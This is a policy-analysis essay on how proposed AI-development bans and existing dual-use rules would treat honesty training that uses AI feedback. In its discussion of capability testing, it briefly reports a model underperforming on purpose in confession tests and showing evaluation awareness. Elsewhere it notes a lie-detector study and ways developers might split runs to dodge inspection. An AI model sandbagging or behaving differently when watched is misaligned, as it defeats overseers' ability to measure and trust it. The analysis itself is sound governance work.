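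Suppose the mark is one percentage point. Let b be the share of questions that only the honesty-trained copy gets right, and c the share that only the control gets right. With n questions, the measured gain and its standard error are

gain = b − c

standard error = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

If b is 6.0% and c is 5.6%, the gain is 0.4 points. With 5,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.48 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends up to 1.3 points. The regulator can't rule out a gain of more than one point, so the training fails. With 20,000 questions, the same gain has an upper limit of about 0.9 points, and the training passes.

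The burden of proof therefore affects the outcome. If a developer only had to show no statistically significant gain, the training would pass with 5,000 questions, and a smaller, less precise test would be even easier to pass. A developer that instead has to show the gain is below the mark has a reason to run a thorough test.

A one-point limit on accuracy gains would exclude some apparently harmless training, such as the consistency training that raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy by 1.9 points. A higher limit would allow that training, but also some training that adds real knowledge.

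Ren and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any such procedure would last. Researchers have tried to prevent safetywashing by agreeing to hold the model constant when they compare safety methods, but later work tended to drop these restrictions once a benchmark became popular. A law could enforce the restrictions, but developers would still have the same incentive to weaken them. Ren and colleagues recommend measures that exclude capability by design, such as RMS calibration error.

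### How the test could mislead

The choice of control can decide the result, as the RLCR figures showed. A control trained only for accuracy isolates the effect of the honesty reward, but using one would also let a developer run any accuracy training it liked, as long as it gave both copies the same training. The regulator would therefore have to decide separately whether the control's training was legal.

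Averages can hide a gain in the skill that matters most. If a model improves by six points on AI research and not at all on 11 other subjects, its average gain is half a point. A regulator could set a separate limit for each sensitive skill, but each added limit makes it more likely that harmless training will exceed one by chance.

A developer could also pass the test ten times, gaining 0.9 points each time, and end up with a model nine points better. To prevent this, the regulator could cap the total gain across all exempted runs.

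A higher score after honesty training doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows more. The training might only have made it more familiar with the test's format. To check this, the tester could give the copies with and without honesty training worked examples and several attempts at each question. If the difference in their scores disappears, the training mainly elicited abilities the model already had, and no test can settle whether that counts as a capability gain.

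A model might also underperform on purpose, as OpenAI's did in one of the confession tests, or recognize the test and behave differently. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.5 noted the model's tendency toward "evaluation awareness", or recognizing when it is being tested. If honesty training makes a model less willing to underperform on purpose, the test will record a gain in honesty as a gain in capability.

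Chance differences between training runs also add error. The confidence interval above covers only the choice of questions, but two runs with identical data can produce somewhat different models. A careful tester would train each copy several times, which would be very expensive for a leading model. A developer could run the comparison on a smaller model first, but the result might not carry over. Ren and colleagues found that larger models more often gave consistent answers about their beliefs, so the honesty measure itself works differently at different sizes.

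The test also takes place after training, so a regulator would learn that a run had made a model more capable only once that model existed. A rule that relied on the test would have to let the developer train first, then restrict the release or further use of any model that failed.

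## How two proposed bans would treat honesty training

Two proposals would apply earlier than a before-and-after test can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, has drafted an international agreement that would limit the computation in a training run and separately restrict research. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. Neither the agreement nor ControlAI's later statements of its rule mention honesty training, so the conclusions below about particular training methods are inferences from the wording.

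### Limits on computation

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would have preferred to limit training by what the finished model could do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the number of arithmetic operations in each training run.

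The agreement defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters, or weights. The definition lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it covers any honesty training that changes a model's weights. Post-training includes any training on a model that existed before the agreement took effect. Neither definition depends on the developer's aim.

| Operations in one run | Post-training | Other training |
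|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Report and approval | Report and approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Banned | Report and approval |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

To get approval, a developer would show its training code and data to the agreement's Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the facility to check that the code used only techniques on the body's whitelist, and either country's inspectors could refuse approval. The body could also ask for copies of the model during training, and could pause the run if the model showed worrying capabilities or behavior.

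The draft doesn't name any techniques for the whitelist, so nobody can yet tell whether it would include training with an AI judge. A list of techniques would be a clumsy way to single out honesty training. For example, a whitelist that named only the algorithm behind the abstention method TruthRL would also approve training that rewards only accuracy. Inspectors could tell the two apart only if the list also specified the rewards.

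The agreement lets its technical body authorize exceptions for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and other activities that the body's director-general considers safe. Either country can veto an exception. An exception could permit a supervised run above 10²⁴ operations, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The draft doesn't specify whether an exception could also lift the lower limit that applies to post-training, which is the one that matters for honesty training.

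Safety evaluations measure a model, but honesty training changes it, so honesty training would probably have to qualify as one of the other activities that the director-general considers safe. The article depends on whether an activity is safe, and training done for a safety purpose can still be unsafe. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, sounds more like it describes a purpose test, though, because it says the exceptions cover runs for "narrow safety or medical purposes".

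Under another clause, if a developer exceeds the limits without authorization, its work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company that used 2 × 10²³ operations to make an existing model more honest could therefore not defend itself by proving that honesty was its only aim. That aim could help the company only when it applied for an exception beforehand.

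### Two training runs

A common rule of thumb estimates the size of a run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and training takes about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of honesty data. The run needs 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is about 1/240 of the monitoring threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run at the threshold would take about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. The same chips would finish the honesty run in about 45 minutes. The agreement also lets people keep up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities, so the developer could train the model without an inspector seeing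 the run or the hardware.

Suppose a larger developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, since many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. This run needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²² operations. That exceeds the monitoring threshold by 20%, so the developer needs approval. Training the same model would reach the threshold for the post-training ban at about 83 billion tokens.

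Published honesty experiments often use far less compute than the threshold. Tian and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to prefer the more factual of two biographies, using ten drafts for each of 296 people, which gives at most 13,320 pairs. If each draft averaged 300 tokens, one pass through all the pairs would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 1/30,000 of the threshold.

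The rule of thumb leaves out some of the computation in training with AI feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model also writes the answers, at about two operations per parameter per token, and the judge reads them. Suppose the larger model trains on 8 billion tokens that it wrote itself. Training alone takes 9.6 × 10²¹ operations, just under the threshold, but writing the answers adds 3.2 × 10²¹ and puts the total over it. The agreement doesn't specify whether the writing or the judging counts. Article IV, which contains the training limits, also has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model, so a developer might try to avoid inspection by splitting a run in two.

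### Research judged by its effect

A small run can still break the agreement if it is part of restricted research. Article IV governs how much computation a developer uses, and Article VIII separately governs attempts to find better methods. A company that trains its model with RLCR, the published reward for accurate confidence, is using a known technique, but a team that tests ten replacements for part of that reward is doing research, even if each test takes only 45 minutes.

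Article VIII restricts improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that "would significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". It also restricts improvements that would dramatically reduce the computation needed, along with decentralized training methods and better AI chips. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities.

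These conditions all concern what the research would do, so Article VIII is an effect test. Its opening words, "For the purpose of", refer to the agreement's own purpose of preventing superintelligence. The researcher's purpose doesn't matter, and the article has no exemption for safety research.

Most honesty research would probably pass this test without one. Teaching a model to decline questions it would get wrong does not obviously bring it closer to superintelligence, and the word "significantly" allows small side effects, such as the one- or two-point changes in accuracy that sometimes follow training against sycophancy.

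But Scher and colleagues add much broader notes to the article, writing that the ban would need to cover all research that "might increase the capabilities of AIs", including research on post-training and on how finished models run. Under that wording, a researcher would have to worry about any plausible capability gain. The conflicting results for Meta's factuality reward suggest that such gains are hard to rule out in advance.

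A division of the technical body would classify restricted research as either banned or controlled, and controlled research could continue under monitoring. The division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundaries, so a team could ask for a ruling before it started. If the division banned a method, the participating countries could not fund, teach or publish research on it. Independent groups would then find it much harder to check a developer's claims about honesty training.

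The agreement has no general rule against using AI to improve AI. A developer may use one model to judge another as long as the training run stays within the agreement's limits and the research wouldn't have a forbidden effect. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence just by running. That judgment may need revising, because AI systems have since taken on a growing share of research at the leading laboratories. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on what running models do would have to be more invasive than controls on training.

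Scher and colleagues are also skeptical of using AI to speed up safety research. Some people argue that a short pause would be enough because AI systems could soon work out how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues call this an "irresponsible gamble", since early systems might be unable to solve the problem, or might be impossible to trust or control. They would therefore be unlikely to accept safety as a general excuse for automated research. But their argument is about building and relying on very capable AI systems to do research, and it is much weaker against using a current model to check biographies.

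### The stricter draft on the book's website

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a related proposal titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft begins with nearly the same commitment not to develop superintelligence. Its Article IV sets the same computation limits but makes approval easier to get. Its research rules are considerably stricter.

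| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for runs above 10²² operations | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Automatic after 30 days if the treaty agency doesn't respond, though it can extend the deadline |
| Permitted techniques | Whitelist | No whitelist |
| Exceptions, including safety evaluations | Technical body decides, subject to a veto | Two-thirds vote of the executive council |
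| Restricted improvements to training methods | Those that significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut computation | Those that raise capabilities or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient |
| Research on specific applications | Allowed if it doesn't advance general capabilities | No separate permission |

The website's research rule sets no minimum size for an improvement, so as written it would restrict a method that raised a model's general accuracy by a tenth of a point. The rule applies to "methods used to create frontier models". The MIRI agreement defines that term but doesn't use it in Article VIII. Its definition includes data generation, reinforcement learning algorithms and the rest of post-training, but excludes prompting, which doesn't change a model's parameters. If the website draft gives the term the same meaning, its research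 rule covers both synthetic data and AI feedback.

The reference to efficiency creates another problem for honesty training. Developers use AI judges largely because they are faster and cheaper than people, so a better judge makes AI development more efficient even if the trained model gains no capability. Training a model to abstain could raise a similar problem, because a firm that sends a specialist only the questions the model declines is arguably using AI more efficiently.

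Under this draft, too, restricted research may be either controlled or banned. An honesty researcher might therefore be able to continue under supervision, but the draft does not instruct the agency to treat safety research more leniently.

### ControlAI's rule against AIs improving AIs

Andrea Miotti and two coauthors published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The plan's first phase aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and one of its four conditions is "No AIs improving other AIs." The others would rule out superintelligent systems, systems that can escape their computing environment, and systems whose behavior developers can't predict and keep within bounds.

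The plan's condition applies only to "found systems", meaning AI systems that developers obtain through mathematical optimization, not AI or other software that people write themselves. The condition would therefore allow a handwritten program to compare a model's answers with an answer key and supply the reward for training, but would not allow a language model to do this, because an optimization algorithm found its weights.

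When the plan came out, one reader objected that the condition would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful, and that it would add little protection beyond the other three conditions. The authors replied that the definition of found systems makes the condition much less burdensome, because it affects a very small share of AI activities and leaves most harmless software alone. A follow-up comment pointed out that the definition seems to cover nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, so the rule would still be burdensome.

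The reply works for spreadsheets and spellcheckers, but it hardly narrows the rule for honesty training, where every AI judge is a found system. The preference model in reinforcement learning from human feedback is also a found system, even when people supply every rating. A strict reading of the condition would therefore forbid the standard way of training a chatbot. Developers could still use direct preference optimization on human comparisons, since that method needs no preference model.

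The rule could also be too weak in practice. Another reader argued that regulators can't easily block better algorithms by monitoring large data centers. For example, a developer could use an AI judge in a run like the 45-minute one without a large data center.

ControlAI restated the rule in March 2025 in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI*, a submission to a White House consultation. This version would forbid any AI system to improve another or develop a new one, "particularly those not directly written by humans". It is broader than the original because the word "particularly" makes found systems the main concern without limiting the rule to them.

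In the submission, ControlAI also proposes a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, a thousand times MIRI's monitoring threshold. A regulator could still enforce the ban on AIs improving AIs against models of any size. The 45-minute run would need no licence, but it would be illegal if it used an AI judge and the ban covered such judges.

The submission includes no exemption for safety work, but it explains that the rule is meant to prevent runaway AI development that humans can't control. A sympathetic regulator could rely on that explanation to permit an AI judge that people had chosen, set up and could switch off, although the wording doesn't require this. ControlAI would ask developers to declare a purpose when they build an application on a licensed model. That declaration concerns how people will use the model, so it wouldn't excuse how the developer trained it.

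ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a campaign plan that followed *A Narrow Path*, is worded more narrowly and would prohibit "superintelligence precursors such as automated AI research". An AI judge that labels claims as true or false does one task within a project people designed, so it might not count as automated research. An AI agent that devised and tested new honesty rewards by itself almost certainly would. This plan has no exemption for safety work either, so whether honesty training was allowed would depend heavily on which of ControlAI's phrases a legislature adopted.

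### Three kinds of honesty training

The table applies the rules to three methods from earlier sections. The first two columns concern research, so they cover the case where a developer is trying to improve the method. The last column uses ControlAI's 2025 wording.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking by an AI judge | Probably allowed | Probably restricted | Probably forbidden |
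| A model's own answers as data against sycophancy | Probably allowed | Depends on the results | Unclear |
| Confession training | Probably allowed | Unclear | Depends on the meaning of "improve" |

The MIRI agreement would probably allow Meta's fact-checking reward, because the gains look like better use of existing knowledge, which is far from superintelligence. However, Meta's researchers also made the checking much faster, and the website draft could restrict that work just because it improves efficiency.

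Under ControlAI's wording, the judge is an AI system whose scores improve another AI system. The developer could use people instead. At the earlier rates of about $4 and nine minutes per biography, people could check all 2,960 drafts in an experiment like Tian and colleagues' in roughly 440 hours for about $12,000. A reinforcement learning run that scored 100,000 answers would take people 15,000 hours and cost about $400,000, and training would have to pause at every step until the scores were ready. The ban would therefore push developers toward training on a fixed set of answers that people had already checked.

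ControlAI's rule covers AI systems that improve "other" AI systems, but in consistency training the model trains on its own answers. The submission would separately ban "autonomous self-improvement", but it is hard to call the process autonomous when people choose the questions, add the pressure and start the training.

Wei and colleagues' earlier method is even harder to classify, because a handwritten program generates the examples and the model only filters them. If that counts as an AI improving an AI, the rule might also forbid a developer from testing a model and writing more examples of whatever it got wrong, which few people would call AI-driven development.

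Whether the website draft would restrict consistency training could depend on which model the researchers tested. The training slightly raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on neutral questions but slightly lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The draft restricts methods that "would improve model capabilities" but has no rule for methods with mixed results. Neither change seems large enough to matter under the MIRI agreement.

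Confession training has the best case under the MIRI agreement's research rule, because OpenAI designed it to leave the model's answers unchanged. The computation limits are a bigger obstacle because they apply to a whole run, and OpenAI's researchers want to include confessions in all the reinforcement learning behind the company's products. Suppose such a run takes 1.5 × 10²³ operations, of which confessions account for 5%. The agreement would ban the entire run, including the confession training. If the developer trained the confessions separately, that training would need only 7.5 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the monitoring threshold. The agreement would thus favor training honesty separately, using something like the removable adapter that Dietz and colleagues developed.

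Confessions could also make later training more effective by exposing flaws in a developer's tests. The website draft might therefore restrict research on confessions, even if the confessing model became no more capable.

Whether ControlAI's rule would allow honesty training with AI feedback depends on what it means to "improve" a model, which the submission doesn't define. If it means making the model more capable, the rule might allow a judge that rewards only honest confessions. The regulator would then need a way to show that capability hadn't changed, which raises the same measurement problems as the before-and-after test. If it means making the model better in any respect, the rule would forbid almost all safety training that relies on AI feedback. This broader meaning would also conflict with ControlAI's condition that developers make a robust case that a model will remain predictable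 and controllable, because honest confessions could help a developer make that case, but the developer couldn't use an AI judge to train the model to give them.

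## Purpose tests in existing rules and the case for and against an honesty exemption

Neither ControlAI's rule nor the article on research in MIRI's agreement exempts safety work, so anyone who wants to protect honesty training would have to draft an exemption. The bill Ro Khanna was planning in September offers little guidance, because its ban would depend on whether federal safeguards exist, not on why a developer uses AI.

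Some laws regulate AI research without banning it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organization Apollo Research, cites California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. This requirement doesn't prevent honesty training, so the law needs no exemption for it.

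A ban needs a line between permitted and forbidden work. Governments have drawn such lines for toxic chemicals, scientific AI systems and dangerous pathogens, and each time they gave the researcher's purpose a different weight.

### Chemical weapons: purpose and quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, can't ban all toxic chemicals because industry and medicine need many of them. Article II counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty allows, and the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes" (English text on the website of Japan's economy ministry, METI).

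The allowed purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a model United Nations conference, also lists law enforcement and military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity.

The quantity condition lets inspectors test a claim about intent. A laboratory studying antidotes to sarin can justify a few grams of it but not a truckload. A country may hold at most one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Member countries declare their holdings, and international inspectors check the declarations.

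Mixed motives are rarely a problem under this treaty, because it forbids one purpose and allows nearly all others. A pesticide maker may want both profits and better harvests, and the treaty allows both. A ban on AI improving AI would instead forbid capability gains, which are the normal commercial purpose, and allow safety as an exception. A company that wanted both an honest model and a better product would then have one permitted motive and one forbidden motive.

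Drafters could still borrow the quantity condition. If a developer declared a small honesty run, like the 45-minute one described earlier, and inspectors found one a thousand times larger, they would have good reason to doubt the stated purpose. But the amount of computation is a much weaker clue to purpose than the size of a sarin stock. Tian and colleagues used rankings that would fit in less than a kilobyte to change how a model wrote biographies.

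The treaty's reference to types may be more useful, because an inspector could ask whether each part of the reward fits the declared purpose. A penalty for false claims fits honesty training, but a bonus for passing coding tests doesn't.

### The EU AI Act: scientific research and nothing else

The research clause in the EU AI Act determines which AI systems are exempt from the Act's requirements, not which research is legal. Article 2(6), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes any AI system or model "specifically developed" and put into use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25, on the AI Act Explorer website, adds that any other AI system remains covered even if someone uses it for research.

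Pistillo reads the word "sole" to mean that a system with a scientific purpose and any other purpose falls outside the exclusion. The words "specifically developed" cause a separate difficulty for AI feedback, because researchers often use a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o as the judge, and OpenAI didn't build GPT-4o for research alone. The clause refers to "AI systems or AI models", so Pistillo leaves open whether a research system built around such a model could qualify.

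Under the Act, product-oriented research is exempt only until the resulting system is put into use or on the market. The Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH describes scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research as scientific development related to a product. Pistillo suggests that scale and purpose could help separate the two in AI as well.

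His examples suggest that honesty training can be either scientific or product-oriented. The scientific ones include an experiment in which Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector in a model's post-training to see whether the model became more honest or learned to fool the detector. The product-oriented ones include reinforcement learning that patches vulnerabilities in current AI systems, which is close to what OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5 against sycophancy. A sole-purpose test could therefore protect research into whether honesty training works, but not its use on a model that people rely on.

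Pistillo sees problems with both scale and purpose as criteria. Scale can mislead because some pure science projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider. Purpose alone is unclear because a general scientific finding may later help to train more capable models. The reward used in RLCR is such a finding, since any company can read the paper and use the reward.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that an online demo of research output can count as an AI system under the Act. An academic who put an honesty-trained model on a website for others to test might therefore have to comply with it. Companies could also exploit the exemptions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, describes hypothetical tactics such as deploying a system offshore or splitting a model across several systems.

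Article 2(6) requires no specific evidence, application or certificate, so developers make the first judgment about their own purpose.

### Dangerous pathogens: what the research is likely to produce

American policy on pathogen research gives good intentions much less weight. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined dual-use research as work "conducted for legitimate purposes" whose results people could use for good or harm. Because a legitimate purpose was part of the definition, researchers couldn't cite one as a defense.

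Oversight depended instead on results that experts could "reasonably" anticipate, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily. Under the policy, this meant that people with relevant expertise would expect the result with a "non-trivial likelihood". They didn't have to be confident that it would happen, but a result they considered highly unlikely didn't count.

On July 20, 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced that policy. It bars federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. Research that could meet this definition needs an independent review before it can receive money. The new policy's definition of "has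 the potential" repeats the old standard almost word for word.

A researcher's purpose now counts mainly against them. Seeking a listed outcome can bring a project under the ban, but seeking a vaccine doesn't exempt a project that carries a substantial risk of such an outcome. Nobody therefore has to decide which of a scientist's motives is the real one. Reviewers should still weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures, such as a vaccine, against the possible harm.

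The policy also requires far more evidence than the EU clause. The lead researcher must attest in writing whether a project meets the definition, and the institution must certify, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful. For potentially dangerous work, the researcher and institution also prepare a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to prevent the forbidden outcomes. If a funded project later appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. After a violation, an institution can lose its funding for up to five years.

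The review body may also audit up to 25% of the statements declaring that a project raises no concern. If it audited a random 25%, an institution that made one false statement in a year would have a 25% chance of having it audited. An institution that made eight would have about a 90% chance of having at least one audited (1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90).

An equivalent AI rule would need a different source of leverage, because leading AI companies don't depend on federal research grants. It would also face complaints like those about the pathogen rules. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording is too vague. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), experts warn that the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks.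 A broad ban on AI feedback could do similar damage if it stopped people from learning how to make models admit their mistakes.

Suppose a ban on AI feedback used each of these tests in turn to prevent significant gains in general capability. The table gives the probable results for three kinds of honesty training that use an AI judge.

| | Honesty purpose, with matching methods and amounts | Sole purpose of scientific research | Capability gain sought, achieved or substantially risked |
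|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL's reward for abstention | Allowed | Allowed in a laboratory study, but not for a product | Unclear, since accuracy rose by 6.7 points with documents and fell by 1.1 from memory |
| Meta's fact-checking reward | Allowed if the reward for relevance fits the purpose | Allowed in a laboratory study, but not for a product | Probably needs review, since answers contained more supported claims |
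| OpenAI's confessions | Allowed | Not allowed if they also improve later products | Probably allowed, after a check that the answers hadn't changed |

The test based on likely results is the hardest to apply, but it is the only one that would give the same answer if a company moved the same training from a laboratory to a product.

### Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has tried a private restriction on AI development. When it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it limited the model's help with building frontier language models. The system card lists pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design as examples of the targeted work.

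Anthropic had more than one reason for the limit. It worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, and it noted that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought Anthropic had "fully legitimate reasons" to keep others from using the model this way. Under a sole-purpose test, the limit itself would not have counted as a safety measure.

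At first, users couldn't see when the limit applied. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic planned to weaken the model's help by changing the prompt, steering internal activations or slightly adjusting the weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Zvi quotes the passage at greater length in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, including its promise that Claude would "still respond helpfully".

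Many researchers considered this dishonest. They thought a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) argued that small software companies now train models too, and that one that received bad advice couldn't tell whether Claude was confused, the task was impossible or a hidden limit had taken effect.

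The critics objected more to Anthropic's conduct than to the model's. A model weakened by steering might still say what it believes, so a test such as MASK, which compares a model's statements with its beliefs, could fail to detect the problem. The user would still have a false impression of how hard the model was trying. An exemption based only on the model's honesty would not account for this kind of deception by its developer.

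Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It explained that a visible limit takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower, with very few false positives, and let the company release the model sooner.

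Under the revised system card of June 11, Anthropic's apps pass flagged requests to a less capable Opus model and tell the user. Developers who connect to Fable directly receive a refusal and the reason for it, unless they have chosen an automatic fallback. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the system.

False positives are hard to avoid when the target is rare. Suppose 300 out of every million requests concern frontier development and a filter catches them all. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will stop about 1,000 harmless requests, which is more than three-quarters of all the requests it flags. A regulator that screened training runs for forbidden research could have the same problem.

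The June card's description of the limit includes no exception for safety research. The limit depends on the activity, and Anthropic expected it not to affect the vast majority of AI research. Fable would therefore probably help someone design a new reward for honesty, but it might not help someone build the infrastructure to test that reward on a huge model, even for a good reason. By contrast, Anthropic planned to give vetted users access to the unrestricted biology capabilities.

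How the limit applies to newer models is less clear. The introduction to Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 describes safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but doesn't mention frontier development. That omission doesn't show that the company dropped the limit.

### The case for an exemption

Supporters of an exemption can argue that people need models to be honest in order to supervise them. An operator who can't trust a model's account of its own work has to check that work another way, which becomes harder as models take on longer tasks. This argument is strongest for confession training and training against lying, because both concern what a model reveals about itself. It is weaker for training that removes errors from biographies, since a model can write an accurate biography and still hide what it did on another task.

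Supporters of an exemption can also argue that most of the gains come from elicitation. Abstention training, consistency training and fact-checking rewards mainly changed how models used what they already knew. This matters if the aim of a ban is to prevent runaway self-improvement. A model can't recall more than it has learned, so repeated rounds should produce smaller and smaller gains unless the developer adds knowledge or skills some other way.

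That argument is less convincing if the ban is also meant to keep dangerous abilities from being used, because elicitation can bring out a lot, as it did with the censored Chinese models.

A ban on AI feedback would also mean that developers had to live with known faults or correct them by other means. Restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, can't correct faults that the earlier version already had, and relying on users' ratings might make flattery worse.

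But some of those other methods work well. RLCR improved calibration using answer keys and a program, and Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy with examples that a program assembled from existing data. So the argument from known faults is strongest where no answer key exists, as with long answers and confessions.

### The case against an exemption

Almost any developer could claim an honesty purpose, because most post-training affects whether a model's answers are true, and the main evidence of purpose is documents that the developer writes itself. OpenAI described its work on sycophancy as safety in one document and style in another. A purpose test might do little more than lead companies to keep records that support the exemption.

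Reliability is also much of what customers pay for. It matters even more for AI systems that do research, because errors accumulate over a long task. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, it finishes without an error about 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, that rises to about 61%. This calculation exaggerates the effect because it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them. Even so, training that halves a small error rate could noticeably speed up the automated research that a ban is meant to prevent.

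The techniques also transfer easily to other purposes. TruthRL differs from accuracy-only training in a single number, the score it gives to "I don't know". Meta's researchers made fact-checking much faster, and a developer could use much of the same engineering to check answers for other qualities. Constitutional AI was first used to train for harmlessness, but a developer can replace its principles with any others that a model can use to judge answers.

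Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of such transfer. Paul Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI, partly as a step toward safer AI. Critics argued that it made language models more useful and profitable, and so sped up the arrival of dangerous ones. Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Christiano replied that the method had not yet made much difference to profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He thought others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He also expected safety research to account for only a small part of overall progress, since few people did it and they weren't trying to increase capability. He argued that avoiding the method might even cause problems later, because people would underestimate what models could do and then face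 a more sudden jump in capability.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought the method had contributed to ChatGPT's success, which attracted investment and intensified competition. Christiano answered that a ChatGPT trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. They disagreed about what would have happened without the research, which is hard to establish even in hindsight.

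Christiano argued that safety research adds little to progress, but he wasn't writing about a ban, and a ban would change the argument. Suppose safety research produces 2 units of capability progress a year as a side effect and ordinary research produces 98. A perfectly enforced ban with an honesty exemption would cut progress by 98%, which its supporters would consider a success. But the exempt work would then be the only legal way to build a better model, so companies would have a strong reason to move their best researchers into it. If they recovered a quarter of the lost progress this way, the total would be 26.5 units, more than 13 times the 2 units the drafters had expected.

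His point about a sudden jump supports an exemption. If a ban stopped developers from drawing out what their models already know, regulators could underestimate those models, and anyone who broke the ban could make a large gain with little training. A regulator could reduce this danger by using tests to draw out the hidden abilities, without letting developers release the improved models.

### Approved techniques

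Instead of banning all honesty training or exempting anything a developer calls by that name, drafters could publish a list of permitted techniques, like the whitelist in MIRI's agreement but much more detailed. An entry for TruthRL would have to specify the data, what the AI judge may do, and the score for each kind of answer. An inspector could then compare the developer's code with the entry without guessing at motives.

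A list's weakness is that it goes out of date. The 2026 pathogen policy replaced a list-based approach with a risk-based one, and then drew complaints that it was vague. For honesty training, a list would also favor older methods. Developers would have to wait for approval before correcting a newly discovered flaw in a reward, such as one that teaches a model to pad its answers.

### Capability ceilings

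A ceiling would permit any honesty training that kept capability gains below a set limit. The before-and-after test could measure those gains only after the improved model existed. A rule modeled on the pathogen policy could reduce this problem by having the developer test the model at intervals during training and requiring them to stop and report as soon as a result came close to the limit.

A ceiling on capability gains would work best for methods that are meant to leave ordinary answers unchanged, such as confessions. It would work less well for fact-checking, which is partly meant to make the model better. A low ceiling would give developers a reason to choose weaker honesty training, while a high one would allow real capability gains.

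### Human-only feedback

Drafters could instead allow honesty training only when people supply the judgments. This rule looks easy to enforce, but it raises the earlier question of whether a preference model counts as AI. If it doesn't, a developer could collect a few thousand human ratings and use them to train a preference model that supplies the rest.

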